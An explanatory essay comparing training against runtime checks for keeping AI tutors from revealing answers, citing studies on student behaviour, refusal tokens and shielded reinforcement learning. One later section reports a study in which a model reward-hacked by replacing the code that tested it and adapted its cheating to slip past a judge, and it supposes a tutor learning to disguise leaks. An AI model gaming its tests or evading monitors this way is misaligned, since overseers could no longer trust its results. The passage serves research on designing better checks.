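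Whether training or checking is cheaper depends on how many replies the tutor sends. One TutorRL training run cost about $400. Suppose a check costs 0.2 cents per reply. A course with 500 students who each send 100 messages would pay $100 for checking, and the total would reach $400 only after 200,000 replies. Checking would be cheaper for a small course, while a large platform might save money by training, especially if it could then check fewer replies. But one training run is rarely enough, because a developer usually has to train several versions and start again when a better base model appears.

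Pisan's whole system is also fairly cheap to run. A test of about two dozen turns cost less than a dollar, or at most about four cents per turn, including the later audit by a stronger model.

### Will students leave?

Neither training nor runtime enforcement helps when a student takes the question to another chatbot. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a tutor that an instructor built for about fifteen students. It was excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

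Pisan worries that over-blocking will drive students away and cites *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 885 programming students used a tutor that wrote code only if they pressed a "See Solution" button. Half pressed it on at least one of three problems, and 14% on all three. Those who pressed it on all three averaged 66 on supervised tests, compared with 73 for those who never did, though the gap may be because weaker students needed the button more.

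Not all the students who lifted the limit were trying to avoid work. Some were stuck or short of time, while others had finished and wanted to compare solutions. The tutor also didn't receive the problem description, which may have made its hints worse. The study shows that many students will lift a limit when a button lets them, but it did not measure how many would switch to another tool if they couldn't.

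In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 132 programming students to one of four tutors, all of which withheld complete solutions. Two tutors gave short explanations and two only asked questions. Within each pair, only one tutor could see the problem and the student's code.

Of the students, 15% used another chatbot. The share was highest, at 23% (seven of 30), for the tutor that could see the student's work but only asked questions. With so few students, the difference could easily be chance. Students also rated this tutor significantly lower for helping them complete the tasks, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with at least 4.1 for the others. The most common reason for using another chatbot was inadequate guidance.

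Students may also leave because a tutor isn't good enough. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) surveyed students on a cybersecurity course, and 168 of them (57%) had stopped using the course's AI tutor or were using it less. The most common reason, given by 77, was that it was bad at harder problems. Thirteen had switched to other resources, including ChatGPT.

These findings suggest that the quality of the help matters at least as much as the ban on giving answers. This favours training the tutor to give better hints and setting its checks so that they don't block acceptable help. However, none of these studies compared a tutor trained to withhold answers with one whose limit was enforced at runtime.

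### Training a model to follow the contract

A developer can keep the rule outside the model and train the model to follow whatever rule it receives. LearnLM works this way. In supervised fine-tuning, each example conversation began with a different instruction describing how the tutor should teach. The instructions had to be specific, because a model learns to ignore an instruction that doesn't help it predict the reply. Raters then compared replies by how well they followed the instruction, and the team used these comparisons for RLHF. RLHF improved instruction following much more than fine-tuning did.

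In a system like Pisan's, ordinary code could work out how much help a student may have, and a model trained like LearnLM could write a reply within that limit. Pisan's tutor model receives its limit as an instruction but has had no special training to follow it, so a trained model would probably break the limit less often, and the checks would reject fewer drafts.

Refusal tokens let operators adjust a trained limit while the model is in use. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on replies that began with a marker for either refusing or responding. Before the model writes a reply, software reads the model's probability for the refusal marker and inserts the marker if that probability is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals without retraining.

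The researchers also tried separate markers for five kinds of request. Setting a 10% threshold for two of them raised correct refusals from 85% to 90% for requests that treat the model as a person, and from 86% to 94% for questions with no definite answer. Refusals of acceptable requests stayed at about 12%. In a model with a single marker for everything, the same threshold raised such refusals from 13% to 23%.

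A tutor could use a similar marker to turn withholding on or off for each student, but the marker doesn't guarantee that the model will withhold the answer. In one test, the model answered anyway in 29 of the 1,048 replies that began with the refusal marker, often after a disclaimer. The tutor would still need a check on the finished reply.

### Using the check during training

Shielded reinforcement learning keeps a runtime check, called a shield, in place while the model learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. In one, the shield gives the model a list of safe actions to choose from. In the other, the model chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The shield stays on after training, so the system obeys the rule even if the model has learned it badly.

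The shield must also block any action that would make a later violation unavoidable, just as a car heading for a cliff must slow down well before the edge. A tutor has the same problem when a student collects a solution in pieces, since after enough hints any further help may complete it. But Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield from an exact rule and a simplified model of how the world responds, and nobody has an equivalent model of what a student can infer from each hint.

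Using a shield during training could also make a tutor more likely to draft leaks. Suppose the tutor drafts a reply that gives away the answer, the shield sends a hint instead, and the student then solves the problem. If training credits the draft for this success, the tutor will draft such replies more often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends learning from the action the system actually carried out.

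Developers can also penalise the model whenever the check flags a violation, but the model may then learn to pass the check without obeying the rule. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this with a small model that could cheat on programming tasks by replacing the code that tested its work. They penalised the model whenever a judge or a probe detected cheating, yet most training runs still produced a model that cheated.

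The model had adapted some of its cheating to the judge. With the judge, 29% of cheating replies included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without it, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss cheating in these replies. Simulated checks that made random errors worked at least as well as real checks whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. The model can't learn to exploit random errors, but if a judge always misses the same trick, training rewards the model for using it.

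A tutor trained against a judge that misses leaks phrased as questions could learn to phrase its leaks that way, and the same judge would then miss them at runtime. The runtime check should therefore make different mistakes from the one used in training, and a third judge, or preferably people, should measure the result. Wong and colleagues found that better-designed checks could sometimes reduce cheating to its level before training, so the problem is not inevitable.

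### How much do two layers help?

Suppose a trained tutor leaks the answer in 9% of conversations, as EDUARDO's largest model did, and a check misses 17% of leaks, as Kadir's verifier did. If each of these conversations contains one leaking reply and the check is equally likely to miss any of them, the student receives a leak in about 1.5% of conversations (0.09 × 0.17).

But training may mainly remove the obvious leaks. If the check misses 60% of the subtle ones that remain, the result is 0.09 × 0.60, or 5.4%, more than three times as high. Two layers that both depend on recognising a leak may well fail on the same replies, although Ng and colleagues describe runtime layers as independent.

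The following invented figures are for two tutors with 1,000 conversations each. The same check is used on both, and it misses 10% of obvious leaks and 70% of subtle ones. It could therefore miss 17% of one tutor's leaks and 60% of the other's, depending on how many of each tutor's leaks are subtle.

| Tutor | Obvious leaks | Subtle leaks | Leaks before the check | Leaks that reach students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
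| Untrained | 530 | 70 | 600 | 102 |
| Trained | 15 | 75 | 90 | 54 |

Training reduces the number of leaks before the check by 85%, but the number that reach students by only 47%. To improve the trained tutor further, the developer needs a check that is better at recognising subtle leaks, because even a perfect detector of obvious leaks would stop only one or two more.

Several leaking replies in one conversation would make these results worse, because the check would have to catch every one.

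Training also lets many more students receive a hint that the model wrote for them instead of a less helpful fallback, a benefit that the leakage rate doesn't measure. The check has to stop 498 leaking replies from the untrained tutor but only 36 from the trained one.
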